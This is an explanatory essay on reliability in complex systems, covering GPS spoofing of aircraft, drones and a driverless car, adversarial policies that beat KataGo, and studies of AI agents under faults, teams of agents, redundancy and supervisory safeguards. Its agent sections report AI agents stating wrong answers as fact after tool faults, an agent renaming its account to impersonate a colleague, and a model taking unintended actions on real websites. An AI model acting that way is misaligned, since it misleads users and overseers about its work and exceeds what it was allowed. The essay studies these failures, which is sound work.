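Spoofing can affect a receiver even after the aircraft leaves the area. A receiver stores data about satellites' orbits, and a counterfeit signal can replace these with false data that carry a later expiry time. The displayed position may return to normal while the receiver uses other satellites, then go wrong again hours later when the satellites with false stored orbits rise above the horizon. In August 2024, a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark encountered spoofing early on, and its tracked position jumped about for the rest of the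 journey. OPSGROUP considers false stored data a plausible explanation. As in a metastable failure, the problem outlasts its trigger, but stored data, rather than a feedback loop, sustain it. Fully restarting the receiver usually clears the problem.

Older, simpler equipment often does better when satellite signals are false. A self-contained inertial unit does not use satellite signals in flight, so it cannot pick up their errors. Neither can a basic terrain warning system, which measures height above the ground by radio. In ordinary conditions, newer hybrid inertial units are more accurate, and enhanced terrain warning systems cover the terrain ahead of the aircraft as well as beneath it. These improvements come from connecting systems that used to be separate, but those connections also let false signals in. Hybrid units still calculate a purely inertial position, which can serve as a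 backup if the flight computer can switch to it.

Controllers at one air traffic control centre filed 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024, according to figures the centre gave OPSGROUP. They had to steer 382 aircraft that could no longer navigate on their own, and they recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that nobody had coordinated with them. A false warning may lead a pilot to climb into the path of another aircraft, and repeated false warnings may teach pilots to ignore a real one.

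Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that these false alarms have continued, on routes near the Iran war as well as around the Baltic and Black Seas. OPSGROUP's greatest safety concern is the damage to terrain warnings, because these warnings have done much to reduce crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground.

### Military drones

Much of this interference is aimed at drones, which have no crew on board to notice a wrong position. According to Aviation Week, spoofing against drones became widespread with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, then spread to the Middle East and elsewhere. The magazine gives no figure for how many drones go off course, and armies have good reason to keep such figures secret, but the spread of spoofing suggests that its users think it works.

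Military receivers can use a protected satellite signal that is hard to counterfeit. OPSGROUP describes a tactic in which one state jams this signal so that receivers fall back on the open civil signal, which it then counterfeits. The fallback keeps a receiver working when the protected signal fades by chance, but here it exposes the receiver to a false signal. If the drone had another way to navigate, a receiver that reported "no position" instead of falling back would be safer in a war, though less useful when a valley blocks the protected signal.

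### An experiment on a driverless car's position

Researchers can measure how much an extra sensor helps by replaying the same journey with and without it. Field reports can't show this, because nobody knows what would have happened without the sensor. Others had already deceived the satellite receivers of drones, yachts and Tesla cars, but Shen and colleagues say they were the first to study whether sensor fusion protects a highly automated car. They tested the localisation software of Apollo, Baidu's driverless-car system. The software combines satellite positions, an inertial unit and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses so that the software can match the surroundings to a stored map. In earlier tests, the software's average error was 5.4 centimetres.

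Researchers first used a four-minute recording of a drive in California to test the most that a ten-second attack could achieve. A computer searched for the most damaging false satellite readings in each ten-second stretch. In 76 per cent of the stretches, even these could not shift the car's estimated position by the 90 centimetres or so needed to put it off a local road. The outlier test limited each false reading, and the lidar supplied five corrections before the next one arrived.

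On artificial data without sensor noise, no attack moved the position estimate by more than 8 centimetres. When Shen and colleagues removed the lidar readings from the same data, the error grew exponentially. The lidar helped, which contradicts the ICRC's general view that combining several inputs makes behaviour less predictable.

In the recording of the real drive, however, the estimate moved by more than two metres in 14 per cent of the stretches. These large shifts mostly began when ordinary sensor noise had already made the lidar matching or the fused estimate uncertain, as with the drone's camera in fog. The false satellite reading then got so much weight that the estimate moved away from the lidar's position, and the software began to reject the correct lidar readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this a "take-over effect".

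They then tested an attack that waits for such moments, using six recorded drives. With the best settings for each drive and two minutes to continue, the attack put the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3 per cent. It took less than 35 seconds on average. Good settings were harder to find in advance, and success rates then averaged 84.2 per cent for leaving the road and 80.7 per cent for entering the opposite lane.

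A defence that usually works can still fail this often over two minutes. If 24 per cent of ten-second stretches are vulnerable, and each stretch is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of the 12 stretches in two minutes is vulnerable is 1 − 0.76¹², or 96 per cent. Real stretches are not independent, so the close match with the experiment is partly luck.

The car's other safety systems might not have helped. In designs of this kind, one module detects obstacles and another works out the car's position. Only the second keeps the car on the road, so the obstacle detector could work perfectly while the car drove towards the verge.

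These experiments all ran on recorded or artificial data, so no car left a road. Shen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could follow the car closely and track its true position. Accounting for how the car would steer in response changed the success rates by less than 4 percentage points, which makes the result more credible. However, the result concerns software that Baidu had released by 2020, and it provides little evidence about cars that check their position in other ways.

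### Go programs and trained opponents

A program that plays the board game Go has no sensors to deceive. It receives the exact position of every stone, the rules never change, and the opponent can only make legal moves. If false or noisy readings were the only problem, a program that played better than any human should be very hard to beat.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, then one of the strongest Go programs. They won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at settings that made it stronger than any human. They won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat programs like KataGo without a computer's help.

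KataGo was therefore strong on average, but its users could infer little from this about how it would do against an opponent who had studied it. Once people knew the weakness, they could repeatedly cause the same kind of blunder, so the failure had become easier to predict than the result of an ordinary game between equals.

Perrow's theory explains only part of this. KataGo has interacting parts, a neural network and a search through possible moves, but nothing broke and no failure spread from one component to another. The weakness came from what the program had learned. The same attack worked, without further training, against other Go programs that played above human level. Using one of them to check KataGo's moves would have given less protection than two separate programs seem to offer.

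Wang and colleagues found that the obvious defence, training KataGo against the attack, did not remove its core weakness. The trained versions could counter known examples of the attack but remained vulnerable to new ones.

The attackers had a large advantage because they could practise against KataGo itself without limit. Somebody who meets a machine only once can't do this, but somebody who buys or captures a drone of the same model can practise on it for as long as they like.

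## AI agents under repeated runs, failing tools and misleading inputs

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. The port might use one to maintain its drone. The agent would look up the drone's flight hours, work out which parts are due for replacement, compare suppliers and order a rotor. A surrounding program, called a harness or framework, passes the model's requests to databases and websites and returns the results.

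A Go program has the full board position, but an agent has only the information in its instructions and tool outputs, and either can be wrong. Its mistakes can also affect other people's systems. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Unlike the Patriot batteries of 2003, agents are easy to experiment on. Researchers can run the same task many times, break one tool at a chosen moment, and compare the results with runs in which everything worked.

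### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If one wrong step ruins the task and steps fail independently, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

But agents can repair some of their mistakes. An agent that corrects half of them in time makes a lasting error on only 0.5 per cent of steps, which raises its chance of success from 37 to 61 per cent. Correcting nine in ten raises it to 90 per cent. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from its errors. The model made at least one error in 79 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 96 per cent on another, and later recovered from only about 19 per cent of its wrong steps. At that rate, the chance of success would rise from 37 to only 44 per cent. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the leading models, so its recovery rate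 is a poor guide to theirs.

An agent's steps depend on one another, because it works from a record of what it has already done, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that between 20 and 48 per cent of failures on three sets of agent tasks resembled this pattern of earlier errors leading to later ones. At 99 per cent success per step, a run of 100 steps contains one error on average. About 37 per cent of runs would be error-free if errors were independent, compared with 90 per cent if errors always came in bursts of ten, because only one run in ten would then contain any.

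In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors that caused 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the final failure, but in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents use such evidence to save a run.

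In another released record, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Some failures began outside the agents. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, because a filter meant to block unsuitable text and a routine for finishing tasks interacted to produce a false result.

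### Right once and right every time

An agent's average success rate does not show how consistent it is from run to run. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both in language models without tools. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but they solved an average of only 86 per cent of the groups when a group counted as solved only if 16 answers, four to each variant, were all right.

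Independent errors would have lowered the scores much further. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading model, was right 97.8 per cent of the time, so with independent errors it would have solved 70 per cent of the groups (0.978¹⁶). It solved 92.4 per cent because nearly all its errors fell on the same few questions every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

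Different models also share weaknesses. Fifteen of the 18 failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle, although they had little trouble with the other three variants. As with the Go programs, using one model to check another is therefore a weak safeguard, and an opponent who finds such a question can use it against most of them.

These scores probably understate how well models handle simple questions in general, because the test includes only questions that at least one model got wrong. People who answered one question from each group were right 91 per cent of the time, so the best models did better than people on a single try.

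Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as tool-using agents, running each task five times. Newer models were considerably more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The reliability measure combines consistency, resistance to disturbances and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence. It improved moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same task.

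Progress may have sped up since then, at least on simple questions. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 50 per cent of the groups in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, solved 74 per cent.

### Whether errors become more random

An error that repeats is easier to plan for than one that comes and goes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by splitting a model's error into bias and variance:

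error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 100. Both models have an average squared error of 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the model that always answers 110 and 1 for the model that alternates.

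Researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question and found that variance made up a much larger share of the error in the long attempts, though accuracy was about the same. Difficulty is not the whole explanation, but the comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors. The reasoning may become incoherent first, which then makes the attempt longer.

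Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As model size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

Variance can account for a rising share of error even as behaviour improves. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, total error drops from 100 to 20, while the share from variance rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The improved model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but a larger proportion of its errors are hard to anticipate.

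Two further results are evidence against the idea that more reasoning makes models erratic. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the share of error from variance fell slightly for all but one of them. Kelly and colleagues found a larger benefit in a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which solved 80.5 per cent of question groups with more reasoning, up from 63.1 per cent, although its results on pictures hardly changed. Extra reasoning therefore seems to help when the owner allows it in advance, but an attempt that runs unusually long for its question is a warning sign.

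Averaging the answers from *E* attempts also helps, because it divided the variance by about *E*, though it left the bias unchanged. This is practical for questions but not for actions, because 32 attempts by the port's agent would order 32 rotors.

### Failures that look like success

AI agents can more easily miss a tool failure when the tool returns a plausible wrong answer than when it returns an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two in 1,920 trials with six models and 24 tasks. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but did so in 58.8 per cent when the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number altered by 20 to 60 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the tool had worked, though some of these reports may have concerned real problems elsewhere, such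 as a login message.

With so many false alarms, a warning is weak evidence of an error when wrong results are rare. If one result in 20 were wrong, about nine in ten warnings would be on correct results.

Kraishan also ran each task without faults, which made it possible to distinguish the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9 per cent, but a single timeout, renamed setting or wrong value had no clear effect.

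*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines what agents tell the user after a fault. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with files, databases and web services, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Success ranged from 19 per cent for the weakest agent to 68 per cent for the best, and between 6 and 26 per cent of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. The kind of fault influenced these false answers more than the choice of model did.

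| What the tool did | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Returned garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Refused access | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. When a tool refused access, the agent gave far fewer correct answers than when a tool returned partial data, but the user usually knew that the agent had failed.

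An opponent who wants the port to order the wrong part would therefore do better to shorten the parts list and leave the connection working. Across all nine kinds of fault, an average of 17.3 per cent of runs ended in a false answer, but an opponent who can choose the fault can pick the one in the table's top row, where the rate was 38.3 per cent.

The usual remedies work best on obvious faults. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found that automatic retries raised their weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as little as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. With out-of-date data, the same agent succeeded only three or four times in ten, whatever remedy they tried. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, false answers became less common overall but no less common with partial data.

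They also added a monitor, which combined a second model with code that checked the agent's answer against what the tools had returned. It cut false answers from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent and raised correct ones from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, so in this case an extra part made the system more reliable. With partial data, false answers fell only to 32.1 per cent, because a total can match the rows that arrived and still be wrong when others are missing.

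Estimates of the harm caused by faults vary widely. Rabanser and colleagues inserted technical faults with a probability of 20 per cent and found that most models did nearly as well as before. Many of the same models did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. By contrast, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found that the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 with faults.

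The choice of faults probably explains much of the difference. Iannillo and colleagues based theirs on problems that programmers had reported publicly, and 91 per cent were permanent, so retrying would not help. People are more likely to report a lasting problem than a brief one, which makes this a harsh test. The two studies also used different models. Iannillo and colleagues compared an open model with a version six times its size, and the larger one kept no greater share of its normal score under faults. The framework seemed to matter more than model size, though the evidence for this is weaker.

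### When tasks are longer and conditions worse

Researchers have to vary both task complexity and faults to find out whether complexity makes faults more harmful. Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of simple tasks and 80 per cent of complicated ones when everything works. If faults lower both figures by ten points, the effects of complexity and faults add up, but if they lower the first by ten points and the second by 40, complexity has made the faults more harmful.

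Complexity lowers performance even without deliberate faults. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 with one tool available to 62.3 with seven, and from 82.3 on one-turn tasks to 51.2 on seven-turn tasks. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested models with unreliable tools and found that most did worse on tasks requiring five or more tools than on those requiring three or fewer. Longer tasks are also harder when tools work, so this decline does not show that complexity and faults worsen each other's effects.

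Some evidence suggests that harder or longer tasks do not consistently make agents more vulnerable to disturbances. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between a task's difficulty and how much disturbances affected it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that straying from the tools that successful runs normally use did more harm in short tasks with few tools than in long tasks with many. The paper attributes this to longer tasks giving the agent more chances to get back on course.

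Having more than one route to a solution can also protect an agent. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) blocked some routes by replacing important tools with faulty ones, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. Tools that failed silently did the most damage because agents were more likely to use their results in later steps.

More complicated agents do not necessarily cope better with faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared a simple agent with one that also reflects on its failures and revises its approach. Faults reduced the simple agent's success by 7.5 per cent and the reflective agent's by 10 per cent. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. If the two were equally good at recovering, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The study used just 20 tasks and old models, so its results only hint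 that reflection does harm.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested another precaution, planning one step at a time instead of planning the whole task in advance. When tools became less helpful, the step-by-step agents did no better overall than those that planned in advance. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy with step-by-step planning and 8 with advance planning.

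Results from one setting may not apply to another. *AgentPerturb* (2026) gave agents wrong, redundant or incomplete information. On one set of tasks, redundant information was the most harmful, and changes to written procedures did more damage than changes elsewhere. On another set, leaving a detail out of the user's request did the most harm, which tests on the first set alone would not have shown.

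### Teams of agents

Dividing a task among several agents adds parts and connections. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, with similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 0.631, which was 80.8 per cent higher than the single agents' score of 0.349. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, teams whose agents worked separately and pooled their results scored 0.170, which was 70 per cent lower than the single agents' score of 0.568.

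The difference depends largely on whether the work divides naturally among agents. Agents can read news reports and company accounts at the same time. But making an object in Minecraft takes a short series of steps, and the teams used up their budget on messages about those steps.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams of agents amplify errors 17.2 times when the agents don't communicate and 4.4 times when they have a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination causes, based on the amount of text in the agents' records. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

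The formula picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of new cases but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. A designer can therefore often predict which kind of team will do best, but not how well it will do.

A simple way to combine agents is to take a majority vote. If three agents fail independently and each is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. But if one is right 99 per cent of the time and the other two 80 per cent, the majority is right only 96 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best agent alone. *More Agents, More Reliable?* describes this problem in a vote of three. Under its cautious model, most failures come from the two weaker agents getting the same question wrong and outvoting the strongest.

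*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of whether complexity is harmful under stress, because it varied the connections within a team and also inserted faults into the messages. When faults were present, teams arranged as a chain or a hierarchy completed only about 3 per cent of tasks. Teams with an additional direct link completed 53 per cent, because the evidence could still arrive by the second route when the first was damaged. The link did not help when the fault occurred before the two routes divided, because the same fault then affected both routes, which is known as a common-cause failure.

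The extra link mainly prevented obvious failures. In a matched set of runs, the better-connected teams failed 32.1 per cent of the time, and 51.6 per cent of those failures were silent. Chains failed 94.6 per cent of the time, and 18.6 per cent of those failures were silent. Silent failures therefore occurred in about 17 per cent of all runs for the better-connected teams and 18 per cent for the chains.

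The best arrangement of agents also depends on the fault. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with clumsy or malicious agents in which hierarchies did best, losing 5.5 per cent of their performance while two other arrangements lost 10.5 and 23.7 per cent. A supervisor may correct a bad subordinate, but this helps little if the only message between them is corrupted.

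Adding connections between agents can lose information as well as preserve it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) found that the pattern of connections explained between 7 and 40 per cent of the variation in whether information survived several handovers. The weak point was an agent that merged reports from several others, which a simple chain does not have. This agent tended to drop a requirement that only a minority of the others mentioned.

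*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that teams of seven language-model agents could still agree on answers to school maths problems when six were malicious, in most of the arrangements tested. Teams of traditional software agents could tolerate no more than two or three malicious members. The paper attributes the difference to the language models' ability to judge the answers they receive. This defence suits maths problems because each agent has all the information it needs to check an answer. If only one agent has seen the drone's service record, the other six have nothing to check its report against.

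## Safeguards and the complexity they add

Majority voting among agents is a recent use of redundancy, one of the oldest safeguards in engineering. Voters, supervisors, load limits and human approval all protect a system by adding something that can interact with the parts already there.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Suppose a machine has three channels, any one of which can do the job alone, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion uses. But if 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut or a jammer, the machine fails about once in 20,000 uses, or 50,000 times as often.

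The third channel then adds almost no protection, since two channels with the same shared cause would fail together about once in 19,600 uses. Halving the share of common failures to 2.5 per cent doubles the interval between joint failures to about 40,000 uses. A designer therefore gains much more by giving two channels separate power supplies than by adding a third channel.

Copies of a mechanical part often fail separately because they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this reasoning does not apply directly to software, whose failures come from design mistakes. Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so the same error crashed both Ariane 5's main computer and its backup.

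N-version programming is meant to avoid this problem. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes early systems that used only two versions. A disagreement between two versions does not show which is wrong, but the system can still switch to a safe state. In railway control around Gothenburg, for instance, a disagreement turned the signals red.

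### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more.

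Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Programs from both universities had shared faults, and so did the program by the student with the most experience of real-time software. The programmers probably shared faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

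The result caused a long dispute. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that supporters of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about their work. They had answered some obvious objections in 1986. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but all would soon be working in industry. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions. A million tests represented about 20 years of use, if the radar met something unusual every ten minutes.

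They concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They did not reject the method, and they wrote that their result might not extend to other programs.

The published figures can be used to calculate how much majority voting among three programs would have reduced failures. The 27 programs can form 2,925 different groups of three. An average program failed on 702 of the million tests, while in an average group two or more programs failed together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that figure would have been about one. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, rather than the more than 600 expected with independent failures. Although an engineer could reasonably call this a large improvement, a regulator would also have reasonable grounds to reject a safety case that assumed independence.

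Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently at the very low failure rates required of the most critical systems.

High cost used to discourage most projects from trying N-version programming, which means writing several versions of a program from one specification. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun to experiment with it. Whether the versions make different mistakes matters more than how many there are. One reason to doubt that they will is the exam on which 15 of 18 models failed the same variant of a puzzle, although it did not test programming.

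### When a backup makes things worse

A backup can also introduce new failures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. A single event or traitor may defeat several guards at once ("common-mode error"). Guards may relax because they expect others to be watching ("social shirking"). Managers who feel better protected may take more risks ("overcompensation").

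Suppose that each guard independently misses an intruder 10 per cent of the time, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a traitor who can let an intruder past all the others. The chance that an intruder gets in is then as follows:

| Guards | All miss the intruder | At least one is a traitor | Intruder gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.40% |
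| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.50% |

Each extra guard adds a tenth of the benefit of the one before but the same amount of danger, so security gets worse beyond three guards. The same trade-off applies to machines when a backup can damage what it protects. For example, one of Amazon's redundant updaters deleted a live plan that another had applied.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, added guards to a simulated security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs at real sites. The second and third guards in the example above are still well worth hiring. Sagan's argument is a reason to ask what harm a backup could do, but it doesn't justify doing without one.

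### A simple supervisor over a complex controller

Another approach is to leave the complex part unchanged and limit what it can do. In runtime assurance, a simple program monitors a complex one and takes over before the complex one can cause harm. The best-known version, the Simplex design, has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully check, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly, and a switch that selects between them.

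The switch must act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a neural network steers the port drone between rows of cranes at up to 10 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Braking to a halt from top speed takes *v*²/2*a*, or 10 metres. If the switch checks the distance every tenth of a second, the drone can cover another metre between checks. The switch must therefore trigger braking whenever the nearest crane is within 11 metres.

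Engineers do not need to predict what the neural network will do, because the drone stops in time even if the network steers it straight at a crane. They only have to check the brakes, the switch and the distance measurement. The safeguard adds parts to the design but reduces the number of interactions that matter for preventing collisions.

American F-16 fighters have a similar supervisor that monitors the pilot's flying. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, pulls up if a crash is imminent, and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. The software that froze Atkeson and colleagues' Atlas robot before a fall served much the same purpose.

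The guarantee depends on how accurately the drone measures distance. If it works out its distance from the cranes by comparing its position with a map, the switch must allow for position error. After a minute without satellites, the inertial estimate may be 18 metres out, so the drone must brake 29 metres from where the map places a crane. After ten minutes the error is 1.8 kilometres, and the drone could not fly anywhere in the port. This restriction is inconvenient but predictable, because the software can calculate how fast the error grows.

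A counterfeit satellite signal is more dangerous, because the software will not detect the error and widen its margin. If the signal places the drone 20 metres further from a crane than it is, the drone will hit the crane before the switch acts. The complex controller and its supervisor fail together because they share a receiver. Giving the switch its own lidar to measure the distance directly would remove this shared cause of failure, though fog could interfere with the lidar.

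*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025) reviews research on machines that combine software with physical motion and concludes that no single defence is enough. A monitor that checks whether a program follows its permitted steps does not stop someone from deceiving the sensors. In one attack, researchers used sound at the resonant frequency of a drone's gyroscope to produce false readings, which destabilised the drone.

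Timing can also invalidate the guarantee. Bulusu gives the example of a controller that is provably stable at one sampling rate until another task on the same computer overruns and delays it. If an overrun delayed the drone's next check by a second, the drone could be only a metre from the crane when it started braking, and it would need ten metres to stop. An extra camera could cause such a delay by giving the computer more work, even if it were otherwise unconnected to the brakes. A heavier load has a similar effect, because the drone takes longer to stop than the switch assumes.

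Switching between controllers also causes problems. If the simple controller handed back control as soon as the drone was 11 metres away, the network might steer towards the crane again, and control could pass back and forth until the battery ran out. Designers usually prevent this by returning control only at a greater distance, say 20 metres. An opponent who knows the rule can still stop the drone by flying another object close to it.

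### Load limits and deliberate faults

Overload needs a different safeguard, because in a retry storm each part may be working as intended. One such safeguard is load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the system can answer the rest in time. If 1,400 requests a second reach a server that can answer 1,000, refusing 400 immediately lets the other 71 per cent succeed. If the server accepts them all, the queue grows until nearly every answer arrives too late to be useful.

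Senders can help prevent overload by limiting their retries. If every request may be retried once, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second is stable only below 500 new requests a second, because retries can double the load. If retries are capped at 10 per cent of new requests, the server is stable up to about 909. The cap nearly doubles the safe load without any new equipment, and it works whatever caused the overload.

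A little measured evidence supports limiting how much work a system accepts. In a simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, a shorter queue let a server recover. During the 2025 Amazon outage, all the leases on physical servers were back 74 minutes after engineers began limiting incoming work, though restarting some computers also helped.

A circuit breaker in software stops one program from calling another after too many calls have failed. It waits, sends a trial request, and allows calls again if that request succeeds. The pause gives the failing service time to recover and, like a pause in share trading, loosens the coupling between parts of the system.

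Circuit breakers can also spread a failure. Suppose ten servers share one address and one breaks, so that 10 per cent of calls fail. A breaker that trips when 5 per cent of calls fail will cut callers off from the nine healthy servers as well. If thousands of callers wait exactly 30 seconds before retrying, their requests will arrive together and may overload the service again. Designers can prevent this by adding a random delay to each wait, and can reduce the damage from a single broken server by giving each server its own breaker.

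When a system has so many automatic reactions, engineers often learn how it responds to faults only by causing some, a practice called fault injection. Netflix made it well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random. Fault injection adds little complexity to the design, and it runs error-handling code that might otherwise stay unused until a real emergency.

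Fault injection is good at finding defects, as Alquraan and colleagues showed by cutting network connections. They did not measure whether systems tested this way later had fewer outages.

The number of combinations limits fault injection as it limits other kinds of testing. At one experiment a day, testing every single failure in a system with 30 parts takes a month, but testing every set of three takes about 11 years. Injecting a fault into a vulnerable system can also start the collapse that engineers want to study, as happened when Twitter's engineers deliberately overloaded one service.

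### People as the last safeguard

People can provide information from outside the system, which extra software often lacks. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged an alert from the Soviet missile warning system to be false, when the computer had no way to check the satellite data. A person can also notice that a rule no longer serves its purpose, even if the machine is following it correctly. But this protection works only if people have enough time, have few enough cases to judge and are willing to disagree with the machine.

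A person cannot approve each action of a fast system, but may be able to set its limits beforehand or repair it afterwards. The port drone travels ten metres in a second, and a retry storm can take hold before an engineer has opened the right screen. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which was enough time to fire but not to find better information.

Overload can appear suddenly. Suppose one employee helps driverless cars, each request takes 30 seconds on average, and both the arrival of requests and their length vary at random. If the employee is busy half the time, the average wait for help is also 30 seconds. At 90 per cent it is four and a half minutes, and at 100 per cent the queue grows without limit. An 80 per cent rise in requests, from the first level to the second, therefore makes the average wait nine times as long. Waymo's remote staff had the same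 kind of problem during the blackout. Hiring for an average day leaves little protection, because an emergency affects many cars at once.

Misplaced trust is harder to correct because it comes from good performance. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 recommendations and ten are wrong. An attentive person rejects nine of those ten, but also rejects 2 per cent of the good ones, or about 200. About 96 per cent of the person's rejections are therefore mistaken. Colleagues will reasonably conclude that the machine is usually right when the two disagree, and the person may begin to approve everything.

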